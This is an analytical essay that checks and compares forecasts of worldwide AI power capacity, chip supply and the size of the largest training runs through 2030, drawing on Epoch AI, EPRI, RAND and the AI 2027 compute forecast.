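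The 100 GW came from a study that Epoch AI had not yet published, apparently the one that became the paper with EPRI. That paper starts from 10 GW at the beginning of 2025 and applies several growth rates:

| What the projection extends | Yearly growth | AI power worldwide by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW |
| Chip production, on an ambitious path | 70% | 140 GW |
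| Big technology companies' investment, at its recent pace | 40% | 100 GW |
| The same investment, at the pace Bloomberg Intelligence expects | 5% | 60 GW |

The 64% comes from dividing the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power, 2.3× a year, by an efficiency gain of 1.4× a year. For investment, EPRI assumes a dollar will buy about the same power capacity each year, because computing per watt and computing per dollar improve at similar rates. Its 100 GW estimate for continued investment growth seems too low by its own method. If companies add 14 GW in 2025 and 40% more each year through 2029, the total reaches about 160 GW, although replacing old chips would use up some of that.

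EPRI warns that none of these projections is robust evidence about the end of the decade. They also overlap, since most extrapolate from a recent boom in chips or in spending on them.

In January 2025, the US think tank RAND projected that AI data centres could need another 10 GW during 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 (*How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?*, 2025). According to EPRI, RAND estimated capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 and assumed that AI power would grow with chip production, at 70% a year. It took that rate from earlier work at Epoch AI, which had estimated that chip production could grow by between 30% and 100% a year.

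The results fit the method if the 70% annual growth applies to the capacity that companies add each year. Applied to total capacity, it would turn 10.7 GW into only about 150 GW in five years. Adding 10 GW in 2025, 17 GW in 2026 and 29 GW in 2027 to the initial 10.7 GW gives 67 GW at the end of 2027. Continuing the pattern gives about 200 GW at the start of 2030 and 340 GW at the end of that year, close to RAND's 327 GW. EPRI got 140 GW from the same growth rate because it applied the rate to total capacity and stopped at the start of 2030.

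Epoch AI describes RAND's forecasts for 2030 as ranging from 45 to 327 GW, but a few paragraphs later it gives RAND's highest estimate as around 700 GW, without reconciling the two. One guess is that 327 GW is a central projection with its own upper limit. If yearly additions doubled every year, the fastest rate in the range for chip production, capacity would reach about 640 GW by the end of 2030. The difference matters because Epoch AI used the 700 GW figure to set the aggressive scenario.

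### How much AI capacity exists now

Estimates of installed capacity differ partly because some leave out servers, networking and cooling, and some include chips that are not yet installed in a data centre.

| Date | AI power capacity worldwide | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | about 6 GW, Nvidia and Google chips only | Epoch AI, in the paper with EPRI |
| 2024 | 11 GW | SemiAnalysis |
| Start of 2025 | 10.7 GW | RAND |
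| End of 2025 | about 30 GW, all chips sold since 2022 | Epoch AI |

Two methods support an estimate of about 10 GW of AI server capacity at the beginning of 2025. The first uses the chip count, which was about 4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024, at 1.5 kW each. Installed computing power was doubling about every ten months, and EPRI extends this to around 9 GW in 2025. The second uses the electricity consumption of all data centres, which was 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 GW. RAND attributed 15% of that to AI servers, which is 7 GW of average use, or about 10 GW of capacity if the servers run at 70% of their maximum.

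Epoch AI estimated 30 GW for the end of 2025 by multiplying the rated power of all chips sold by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data centre. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) had reported a figure of over 10 GW from the same organisation. The two are compatible, because the lower one appears to cover only the chips, and 30 GW divided by 2.5 is 12 GW. But the multiplier comes from one type of Nvidia server, so it is uncertain, and the factor of roughly two that Epoch AI uses elsewhere would make the total 24 GW. The estimate also includes chips that were not running at the time.

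Precise worldwide totals for AI power in 2026 are hard to find. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) put the mid-year figure at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. A rough extrapolation gives somewhat more by December. Epoch AI found that computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. If chips' work per watt still improves 1.4× a year, power grows by about 1.9× a year, so 24–30 GW at the end of 2025 becomes about 40–55 GW at the end of 2026. The lower end allows three months for installing new chips.

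That is at or above RAND's path, which implies about 38 GW at this point, and well above the 27 to 29 GW implied by EPRI's two fastest growth rates. The larger multiplier for overheads may explain some of the gap with EPRI. Still, 100 GW in 2030 now looks low. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centres in the US alone could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, twice EPRI's projection for the country. If the US has half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI assumed, the worldwide total would be about 200 GW.

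If 200 GW were available, the median scenario's training runs would use a quarter of AI power rather than half. The original version of that scenario, with its $300 billion cluster, would use less than two fifths, so the cut may have been unnecessary by the check's own standard.

### What the calculation leaves out

The comparison is also too generous because the 50 GW covers only the projected models' training runs, not experiments or unreleased models. If final training runs still took about a tenth of research and development compute in 2030, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, other research would need about 450 GW on top of the 50 GW. If they took 23%, the share Denain and Wu found for MiniMax, research and development would need more than 200 GW in total, not counting the power to run models for users.

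Epoch AI justified giving half of AI power to training with an earlier analysis, which argued that training and inference, the running of finished models for users, should get similar amounts of compute. A company gains from balancing them because more training can make a model cheaper to run, and more compute during use can make up for less training. The actual splits that EPRI collected vary. Google reported using 60% of its machine-learning energy for inference and 40% for training, averaged over three years up to about 2022. Facebook reported 70% for inference, 20% for training and 10% for experiments. Neither the argument nor these figures show that the final training runs of notable models could take half of the world's AI power.

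In the median scenario, final training runs use about 1 GW in 2026, at most a few percent of installed capacity. To reach 50 GW in 2030, training power would have to grow about 2.7× a year, much faster than any projection for total AI power. The share used by final runs could rise as the largest runs get bigger, but the scenario requires a very large increase.

Epoch AI's estimate of total power is also lower because it assumes that every model trains on the newest chips, which do the most work per watt. Epoch AI argues that the largest runs account for most of the total and that their developers do buy the newest chips. That seems right for the median scenario, but less so if more than 50 developers or teams want the best hardware in the same year.

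The assumption that chips run all year is harder to judge. It is a reasonable way to estimate how much computing a chip does, because expensive clusters rarely sit idle. But a company can't always hand its cluster to a rival between runs, and it will probably want the cluster for experiments or for serving users. In the worked example, the runs would need 64 GW instead of 32 if each lasted six months and all of them took place at the same time.

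A larger problem is that the yardsticks measure demand for power or the supply of chips, not the supply of electricity. Epoch AI calls power the strongest constraint on growth through 2030. Yet RAND's projection and most of EPRI's start from chip production or investment and assume the electricity will be available. EPRI says it is unclear whether suppliers can meet the demand it projects. The think tank IFP cited a forecast that US generation would grow by only 30 GW by 2030, while AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power. Ostrovsky is more optimistic, because electricity costs little compared with chips, and companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for gas turbines too. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, but one site is weak evidence that the approach would work for hundreds of gigawatts.

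Demand projections can also be too high for reasons unrelated to power. London Economics International (2025) found that forecasts of US data-centre demand exceeded what the world's chip makers could supply, once it allowed for demand from other countries. CIO Dive reported that meeting the US forecasts would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030. Developers often request grid connections in several places for the same data centre, which inflates the forecasts. The consultancy did this work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group. Its objection is still a good one, though it applies less to the 100 GW figure, because EPRI and RAND worked mainly from chips and spending.

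RAND's and EPRI's figures are also less independent than they look. RAND took its growth rate from Epoch AI, which co-wrote the paper with EPRI. That paper's discussion of how much power training will take also cites the scenario report's five-to-one ratio of total training compute to the largest run's compute.

### The aggressive scenario at the ceiling

Epoch AI chose $1 trillion for the aggressive scenario because the resulting power total fell just within RAND's highest estimate, so the close match is not evidence for the scenario. The scenario requires the power supply to reach that estimate and almost all of it to go to training, leaving hardly any for research or inference. Epoch AI calls this "plausible but unlikely". It judges the $13 trillion of hardware similarly, and can imagine it only if AI automates a large part of the economy by 2030.

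Even "unlikely" seems to overstate this scenario's chances. Investors in it expect trillions in revenue, which would have to come from running models for users. With almost no power left for inference, AI companies would have little to sell.

Epoch AI also applied different power limits to the two scenarios. Training gets half of the expected power in the median scenario but nearly all of the highest estimate in the aggressive one. If training got half of 700 GW and the number of models stayed the same, the largest cluster would cost about $500 billion. With half of RAND's 327 GW, it would cost about $230 billion, barely more than in the median scenario.

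But with the median scenario's number of models, a trillion-dollar cluster would imply about 250 GW for training instead of 700 GW. That is five times the median total and more than the roughly 200 GW that current trends suggest for all AI in 2030, but less than RAND's 327 GW. Epoch AI could therefore have kept the power total down by reducing the number of models near the top instead of the investment. This would have changed the makeup of the industry more than the size of its largest cluster, with a few very rich developers in place of dozens.

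## Epoch AI's limits on the largest training run in 2030

A forecaster can take a trend as given and ask what could stop it, rather than start from what companies might spend. Epoch AI did this in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, nine months before its three scenarios. At the time, the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and were growing about 4× a year. Six more years at that pace would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

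A shortage of power, chips or training data could limit a run of this size, as could latency, the unavoidable delays inside a training run. Epoch AI estimated the supply of the first three in 2030 and how large a run each of the four constraints would allow.

| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, central figure (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US sites | 8 GW (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
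| Chips | 100 million H100-equivalents (20 to 400 million) | 9 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 3 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | nine months of batches, one after another | 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Each range is an 80% interval. The central figure for chips is Epoch AI's own, and the other three are the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. A run has to stay within all four limits, so the lowest one sets its maximum size.

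### Power, the tightest limit

Epoch AI first worked out how much power the trend would require. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest models, on 16,000 H100s with a peak demand of 27 MW, including cooling and other overheads. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But by 2030 chips should do four times as much work per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers should double that, and runs should last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 GW.

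The supply estimate starts from about 40 GW of capacity in all US data centres. Utilities and analysts expected growth of around 15% a year, which gives 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW of that if they grew by 8% a year. The company with the most AI capacity might have a third of the rest, and could devote 80% of its share to one training run:

*90 GW − 60 GW = 30 GW for AI*

*30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW for one run*

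An H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and needs 1,700 W with overheads. With chips four times as efficient, 8 GW supports a peak speed of about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a run of five months, close to the middle of Epoch AI's range of two to nine months, uses 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI expected a single campus to have less power, between 1 and 5 GW by 2030, which would be enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even at 5 GW, a run would have to last more than 300 days to match the trend in training compute. A 100-day run would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

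Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would "likely be feasible". Its estimates suggest closer to even odds, because 2 × 10²⁹ is the middle of the range it gives for the power limit, and the other limits can only lower the chance. "Likely" is justified only if the power estimate was too low.

The 15% growth rate is probably conservative, as Epoch AI itself noted, because it comes from forecasts of how fast data centres would grow, not how fast they could grow if their owners paid for new power plants. Epoch AI calculated that paying for gas plants to run H100s would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips. By 2030 the figure would be 40%, because newer chips need more power per dollar spent on them. Epoch AI still assumed no extra supply because it could not tell how quickly grid operators and regulators would allow an expansion.

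AI capacity has since grown much faster than in this calculation, which takes North America from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. At that rate, 47% a year, North America would have about 10 GW by now. AI data centres worldwide probably have 40 to 55 GW, and if half of that is in the US, the US already has two to three times as much as the calculation implies. US capacity should pass 30 GW in 2027.

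### Chips, data and latency

Chip production in 2024 was short of high-bandwidth memory, which was nearly sold out until 2026, and of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Silicon was not scarce, since two million H100s would have used only about 5% of the capacity of the relevant production process at TSMC, the company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year and planned to increase it by 60% a year until 2026. Epoch AI used such plans as the basis for its range of 30% to 100% annual growth in chip production, which RAND later drew on.

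On the median path, the best-supplied company could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for one run, about five times as many as a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs. This estimate has held up well. Companies had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and if that total keeps growing at the recent rate of 2.6× a year, it will reach about 900 million by the start of 2030. One run could then use about 240 million, under Epoch AI's assumption that 26% of the total would be available to it.

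The data limit follows from a rule of thumb for how much data a model needs. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the size of a model in parameters, its adjustable internal settings. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Under the rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, a model should have about 20 tokens of data for every parameter. So:

*training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²*

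The largest known training datasets had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion. By this formula, all of that text would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the trend requires. Images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, and the total of 900 trillion would be just enough for a run of that size.

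The range is so wide because compute rises with the square of the data. A fiftyfold uncertainty about the number of tokens therefore becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. The number of tokens is uncertain because developers may discard 80% of what they collect as low quality, or train on the same material ten times, and estimates of how many text tokens an image is worth run from 2 to 290. If data turned out to be near the low end, it would be a tighter limit than power.

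Latency matters because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another. Chips can process the contents of a batch in parallel, but the next batch has to wait for the result. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point improves the model very little. Epoch AI assumed 60 million tokens per batch, the size outsiders had guessed for GPT-4. Within a batch, the calculation also has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. That takes at least 120 microseconds per layer, even if the chips working together on it are all in one server.

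Epoch AI calculated that the largest model these delays allow has 700 trillion parameters, several hundred times as many as today's models are thought to have, and that training it would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The model would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. If the run has to finish in nine months, each batch can take a tenth of a second, which is enough for about 850 layers. Communication between servers would raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lower the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Even the bottom of the final range is 15 times what the trend requires in 2030.

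### What Epoch AI kept and changed in 2025

Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Epoch AI now treated continued growth as the default and looked for a compelling reason to expect anything else. It found none in compute, investment, data, hardware or energy. The report has a chapter on investment, which Epoch AI had left aside in 2024, but none on latency.

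Epoch AI raised its projection, expecting the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If the largest 2025 model is taken to be Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the projection is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times the 2024 figure. The cluster would cost about $200 billion and need gigawatts of power. Epoch AI also expected developers to spread large workloads over several data centres to make the power easier to obtain.

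Epoch AI's view of data changed the most. In 2024 it left out synthetic data, which models generate, because the evidence for it was mixed. A year later, developers were training models to reason by having them attempt problems many times and learn from the attempts that succeeded. This turns compute into training data, so Epoch AI argued that compute could keep growing even if the supply of human writing did not.

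It named the causes that it thought most likely to push AI off the trend:

- a change in how society treats AI development, such as a loss of confidence among investors or strict regulation
- shortages of chips or energy
- a change in how companies produce AI, such as the automation of much of their research

Of the listed causes, only shortages could show up in the 2024 calculation. A loss of investor confidence would stop the growth without changing any of the four limits. Automated research, also on the list, could instead push growth above the trend. Epoch AI's summary gives no probabilities for any of these causes, so it is hard to say how confident Epoch AI was that growth would continue.

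One footnote gives a reason to lower the earlier limits on power and chips. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it is running. In 2024 it had assumed that a run in 2030 could use 26%. If the share stayed at 2.5%, the central chip limit would fall to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the central power limit to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

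Epoch AI used a growth rate of 2.3× a year for installed capacity. If that rate holds, training compute grows 4.5× a year and runs get 15% longer each year, a frontier run's share of the world's capacity would grow about 1.7× a year and reach 26% in early 2030. The trend in training compute can therefore last until then, but only if the leading developers devote ten times as large a share of the world's capacity to a single run as they did in 2025. After that, training runs could grow only about as fast as total capacity.

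### Two routes to the power of the largest run

Two other publications from 2025 estimate how much power the largest run or site will need, without asking how much will be available. EPRI started from the growth of training compute and divided it by everything that lets a developer do more computing with the same power:

*growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)*

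Compute had grown 4.2× a year since 2018. EPRI used efficiency gains of 33% to 52% a year, with the high end including a switch to 8-bit numbers. Training runs had been getting 26% to 50% longer each year, but EPRI expected increases of only 10% to 20% a year because many runs already lasted more than 100 days. With the middle values, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6× a year. Allowing for uncertainty in all three rates gives 2.2× to 2.9×.

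From this, EPRI projected that the largest run would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The main text gives a starting point of around 100 MW in early 2025, but five years of growth from there leads to 5 to 21 GW. The published range fits the appendix's figure of 80 MW, a trend line's value at that date. Grok-3, the largest actual run, had a peak demand of about 150 MW, and starting from it would almost double the published range, to 8 to 31 GW. A trend line is the safer starting point, since a single record run may be unusually large, but the choice of starting point affects the projection as much as most of the growth rates do.

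The method also assumes that compute will keep growing at the same pace when runs stop getting longer, so companies have to build bigger clusters to compensate. EPRI acknowledged that companies might accept slower growth instead, so it also extended the past growth of power itself, 2.2× a year, which gives the low end of the range. The low end is more believable because it doesn't require companies to speed up construction just as clusters become hardest to build. Epoch AI added that it had not modelled in detail whether anyone could supply so much power, and that the upper end in particular might not be feasible.

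*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from April 2025, makes a more direct estimate by extrapolating the power demand of the leading AI supercomputers, each on a single campus. In its dataset, that demand had doubled every year since 2019. The largest supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW. If the trend continues, the leading supercomputer will need about 9 GW in June 2030.

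Doubling every year would give more than 11 GW by that date. The 9 GW figure fits a doubling time of 13 months, which also appears in the paper. The extra month lowers the result by a fifth over five years.

The 9 GW is close to the middle of EPRI's range, since 80 MW growing 2.6× a year reaches 9.5 GW. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 9 GW describes a site and EPRI's range describes a training run, which may use part of a site or several sites. Training Grok-3 used about 100,000 chips at Colossus, half of what the site had by March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs needed. If developers keep that much spare capacity, a 9 GW site in 2030 would not mean a 9 GW training run.

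### The largest sites now and in 2028

Data centre construction offers a better test of the supercomputer trend. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It records IT power, which covers chips, servers and networking but not cooling and other overheads. The supercomputer trend, which starts at 300 MW, measures power for the whole facility, so overheads must be added to IT power before the two can be compared. According to EPRI, overheads add 10% to 30% in large AI data centres. Colossus had 278 MW of IT power in early 2025, and adding 10% gives 306 MW, close to the trend's starting point.

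| Date | Trend, doubling every 12 months | Trend, doubling every 13 months | Largest site, IT power | Largest site, whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 300 MW | 300 MW | 278 MW (Colossus 1) | 310–360 MW |
| September 2026 | 850 MW | 780 MW | 946 MW (Colossus 2) | 1,040–1,230 MW |
| May 2028 | 2,700 MW | 2,300 MW | 2,263 MW (Fairwater Wisconsin, planned) | 2,490–2,940 MW |

Colossus 2, also in the Memphis area, is at least a fifth above the trend. Epoch AI expected the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, to overtake it in October 2026 with 1,037 MW of IT power. The largest site planned for 2028, which Microsoft is building in Wisconsin, would be about on trend. To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the capacity of the largest site would then have to grow 1.7× to 1.9× a year, slightly slower than before. A 9 GW site would still be far larger than any industrial facility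 operating today.

The same plans look like a slowdown when compared with the shorter trend since mid-2024, over which the record for IT power has grown 2.3× a year, doubling every ten months. Epoch AI identified three sites that should set records in 2028: Meta's Hyperion with 1,676 MW, an expanded New Carlisle with 1,925 MW, and Fairwater Wisconsin. Each would have only about half the power this faster trend implies.

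It is too early to say that growth will slow. The 2.3× growth rate is based on only six records in two years, and New Carlisle set two of them by beating its own record. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 and 80% of its dates to be within six months. When it randomly varied the six records to reflect these errors, growth ranged from 1.5× to 2.9× a year, and at the slower rates all the planned sites would be on trend. But a site this large takes years to build, so a much bigger one for early 2028 would probably be visible by now. The longer trend, which goes back to 2019, seems the better guide to single sites.

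Slower growth in power would also not slow the growth of computing by the same amount. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months. Meta's Prometheus held that record in May 2026 with 760,000 H100-equivalents, although New Carlisle had more power. Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, almost five times as many, which is a doubling every eight to nine months. It would need about 450 W of IT power for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1,400 W for Colossus 1 in early 2025.

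### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 8 GW in one place could use four sites with 2 GW each. This can work for training because the sites don't have to communicate constantly. Each site processes its part of a batch, and then they combine their updates to the model before starting the next batch.

To see how far apart the sites could be, Epoch AI imagined an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre connecting the main data-centre regions of the US. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and combining the updates requires two trips. At 110 milliseconds per batch, a run could process about 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so distance alone is not a problem.

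The amount of data is a bigger constraint, since the sites have to exchange an update for every parameter. A good network switch in 2024 carried 51 terabits a second. At that speed, the exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters takes about five seconds, and a 300-day run could use no more than 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can run many switches and fibres side by side. Epoch AI estimated that connections could reach 4 to 20 petabits a second by 2030, which raises the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The cost looks small next to the cost of the chips. A 6,000 km cable under the Atlantic that carries 200 terabits a second cost $165 million, so twenty of them would provide 4 petabits a second for about $3.3 billion.

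Companies already train models across multiple data centres on a smaller scale. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 across several sites. None of these runs used close to a gigawatt of power, so they show that the method works but not how much efficiency a developer would lose with millions of chips.

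Splitting a training run between two sites 20 miles apart gives the developer separate grid connections but may not avoid a regional power shortage, because both sites may depend on the same utility and transmission lines. Epoch AI expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the US, to have about 10 GW together by 2030, and doubted that a run using one local network could exceed that. A larger run would have to draw on several regions.

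Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have 890,000 H100-equivalents by February 2027, and the Fairwater site in Atlanta was due to reach 740,000 in June 2026. OpenAI uses both. If the connection between them is fast enough, a single training run could use 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Wisconsin offers alone. Anthropic has predicted that frontier runs will need 5 GW by 2027, spread over a network of sites. The largest site due by early 2027 is an expanded Colossus 2 with about 1.5 GW of IT power, so such a run would need about three sites of that size.

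For this reason, a forecast of the largest site is becoming a poor guide to the largest training run. The size of the run depends more on how much capacity one company controls in total and how much of it the company is willing to tie up. Spreading a run over more sites doesn't add power or chips. Epoch AI calculated the 8 GW for a distributed run as 26% of all US capacity for AI. With the 50 GW that EPRI projects for the US in 2030, the same share would be 13 GW, and a five-month run could use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

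### Whether anyone will pay

Companies may choose to stay below these limits. The largest runs in the three scenarios of 2025, from about 3 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP, are all within the range that Epoch AI gave for power, and the median scenario's run is almost exactly at the centre of that range. The largest run in the conservative scenario is about a seventh of the size that the central estimate allows, although no physical limit prevents a larger one.

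A 9 GW site would cost about $290 billion. That includes $200 billion for hardware and $90 billion for the data centre itself, for which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* allows about $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI argued that spending on this scale could make sense because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and AI that could do even a small part of their work would be worth trillions. Investors might therefore pay if they expected AI to replace a lot of labour, but this is not evidence that they will expect it, and Epoch AI left the question of investment outside its study.

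In 2025, Epoch AI pointed to the revenue of the leading AI companies, which would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it kept tripling each year. That would be enough to pay for a $200 billion cluster, but it makes the projection of compute depend on a projection of sales, which have a much shorter history.

The power limit also depends on money, because utilities build for the customers they expect. If AI companies wanted less power, utilities would build more slowly, and a forecaster who looked only at power supply could mistake the lack of demand for a physical limit.

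## The AI 2027 compute forecast and its later revision

In April 2025, a month before Epoch AI published its three scenarios, Dean (2025) built a fast scenario from the chip supply chain in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a story by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, in which the fictional company OpenBrain automates its own AI research during 2027 and has superintelligent systems by the end of the year. Dean estimated how much compute such a company could have and projected that the world's stock of compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

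### Better chips and more of them

Dean splits the growth of AI computing power into two factors. The first is chip efficiency, which here means speed per unit of silicon area. Dean extends Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35× a year and checks it against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's Rubin chip, which Dean expected to be the standard in 2027, should be six times as fast as an H100 but 2.4 times as large. That makes it 2.5 times as efficient, a gain of about 1.36× a year over three years.

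The second factor is production, which Dean also measures by area, in H100-sized chips. It rises from 5.5 million in 2024 to 25 million in 2027, or about 1.65× a year. Dean estimated this rate by looking for the manufacturing bottleneck.

Like Epoch AI in 2024, Dean found enough wafer capacity for AI chips through 2027. TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines could have made about 70 million H100-sized chips in 2023, and AI chips used about 3% of that capacity. The 25 million chips forecast for 2027 would need 36% of that 2023 capacity. But Dean expected wafer supply to limit production after 2027, slowing its growth to around 1.25× a year.

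Until then, the pace depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the two shortages Epoch AI had also identified. Suppliers planned to expand both by 1.6× a year, but they had managed 2.5× in 2024, so Dean expected output to double every year. Dean then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which gives about 1.67× a year, close to the suppliers' plans. Dean used the same figures for packaging and memory, so the match between them isn't independent confirmation.

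*1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23*

Dean rounds this to 2.25× a year. That is the growth rate of yearly production, and the stock of chips grows at the same rate only if production has been growing that fast for some time. In Dean's table, production and the stock both grow about twelvefold between 2024 and 2027, so the rate fits both.

### The leading company's share

In the forecast, OpenBrain's compute grows faster than the world's because its share also grows. Dean modeled OpenBrain, the leading company, on OpenAI, which he estimated had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, about 5% of the world's total. OpenBrain's share reaches 15–20% by the end of 2027. Its share grows 1.5× a year while the world's stock grows 2.25× a year, so its compute grows 3.4× a year, or about fortyfold over three years.

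This is the least certain step in the calculation. Dean got the higher share by assuming that AI developers' revenue would reach tens of billions of dollars, so that Microsoft, Amazon and others would build for them, leaving less compute for smaller customers. In the forecast, the share of compute used by the rest of the US falls from 23% to 11%, and the share used by the rest of the world falls from 18% to 11%. Google and Meta also move most of their chips from services such as recommendation systems to the development of advanced AI.

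### Where announced spending enters

Dean used the capital spending that companies had announced for 2025 to divide up that year's chips, not to set the world total. Microsoft had announced $80 billion. Dean assumed that 70% would go to AI servers, at $23,000 per H100-equivalent:

*$80 billion × 70% ÷ $23,000 ≈ 2.4 million H100-equivalents*

Microsoft had spent only 55% of its 2024 total on AI servers. Dean raised the share for Google, Amazon and Meta as well. At the 2024 shares, the four companies would have spent about $141 billion on AI servers in 2025 instead of $183 billion, so Dean's judgement that the shares would rise adds 30% to their purchases.

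The forecast purchases leave little of the supply for other buyers. Together with xAI, the four companies get 9.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, while Dean's production model puts world output at 11 million. Everyone else, including Oracle and all of China, would have to share 1.3 million. That is less than the 1.75 million left over in 2024, when world output was less than half as large. Either the purchase estimates were too high or the production estimate was too low. Later sales data suggest that the production estimate, at least, was too low.

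### The checks on power and money

Dean calculated total power last, from the number of chips and the power each would need. Dean forecast that AI would use about 60 GW worldwide in December 2027, including 50 GW in the US and 10 GW at the leading company. The US figure would be around 3.5% of the total capacity of US power plants, which was projected to rise from 1,280 GW to 1,350 GW.

That makes the demand look easier to meet than it is, because other customers already use the existing plants. In Dean's table, AI used only 9 GW worldwide at the end of 2024, so US AI data centres would need at least 41 GW more by the end of 2027. That is more than half of the expected 70 GW growth in US capacity. Dean's check shows that the scenario needs a small part of the US power system, but it does not show that utilities could connect so much new demand in three years.

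The financial check was more demanding. In the forecast, the leading company's yearly compute bill rises from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, and its revenue rises from $4 billion to $140 billion. The forecasting company FutureSearch looked at how quickly the fastest-growing companies had gone from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. Doing it in four years would be a record, but it would fit the trend toward shorter times.

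### Which parts depend on the story

The summary of *Compute Forecast* describes the sections on chip production and on who gets the chips as "relatively informed" and independent of *AI 2027*. The other three sections depend much more on the rapid progress in that scenario. They cover how the leading company uses its compute, how many AI researchers it can run, and its training runs, finances and power. Confusingly, the last two of these sections are also labelled as informed forecasts based on public information.

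The summary of the AI 2027 compute forecast is a better guide than its section on usage, which assumes that AI systems will do most of the research by late 2027. That section projects that the share of compute for research experiments will rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, because AI systems will generate more ideas than they can test. It projects that the share for training will fall from 40% to 20%. Readers who doubt that AI will automate research in 2027 have no reason to accept either projection.

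The first two sections also depend slightly on the story. Dean raised the estimate of chip efficiency in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100, because AI would be helping to design chips. This adds about 5 million H100-equivalents to that year's production. Without it, the world total would still be about 95 million. The leading company's share depends more on the story, since Dean expects AI to help the company develop its own chips.

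### How 2025 and 2026 turned out

Dean's table mixes stocks, measured at the end of a year, with flows, measured over the whole year. The figures for the leading company's compute are averages over the year. The table below compares them with estimates mostly from Epoch AI. The later estimates for the end of 2026 are extrapolations.

| Quantity | Type of figure | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
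|---|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | Stock | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million in operation, 20 million sold |
| World AI compute, end of 2026 | Stock | 40 million | about 42 million in operation, 52 million sold |
| Chips produced in 2025 | Flow | 11 million | about 13 million sold |
| AI data centre spending in 2026 | Flow | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year |
| AI power worldwide, end of 2025 | Stock | 15 GW | 24–30 GW |
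| AI power worldwide, end of 2026 | Stock | 29 GW | 40–55 GW |
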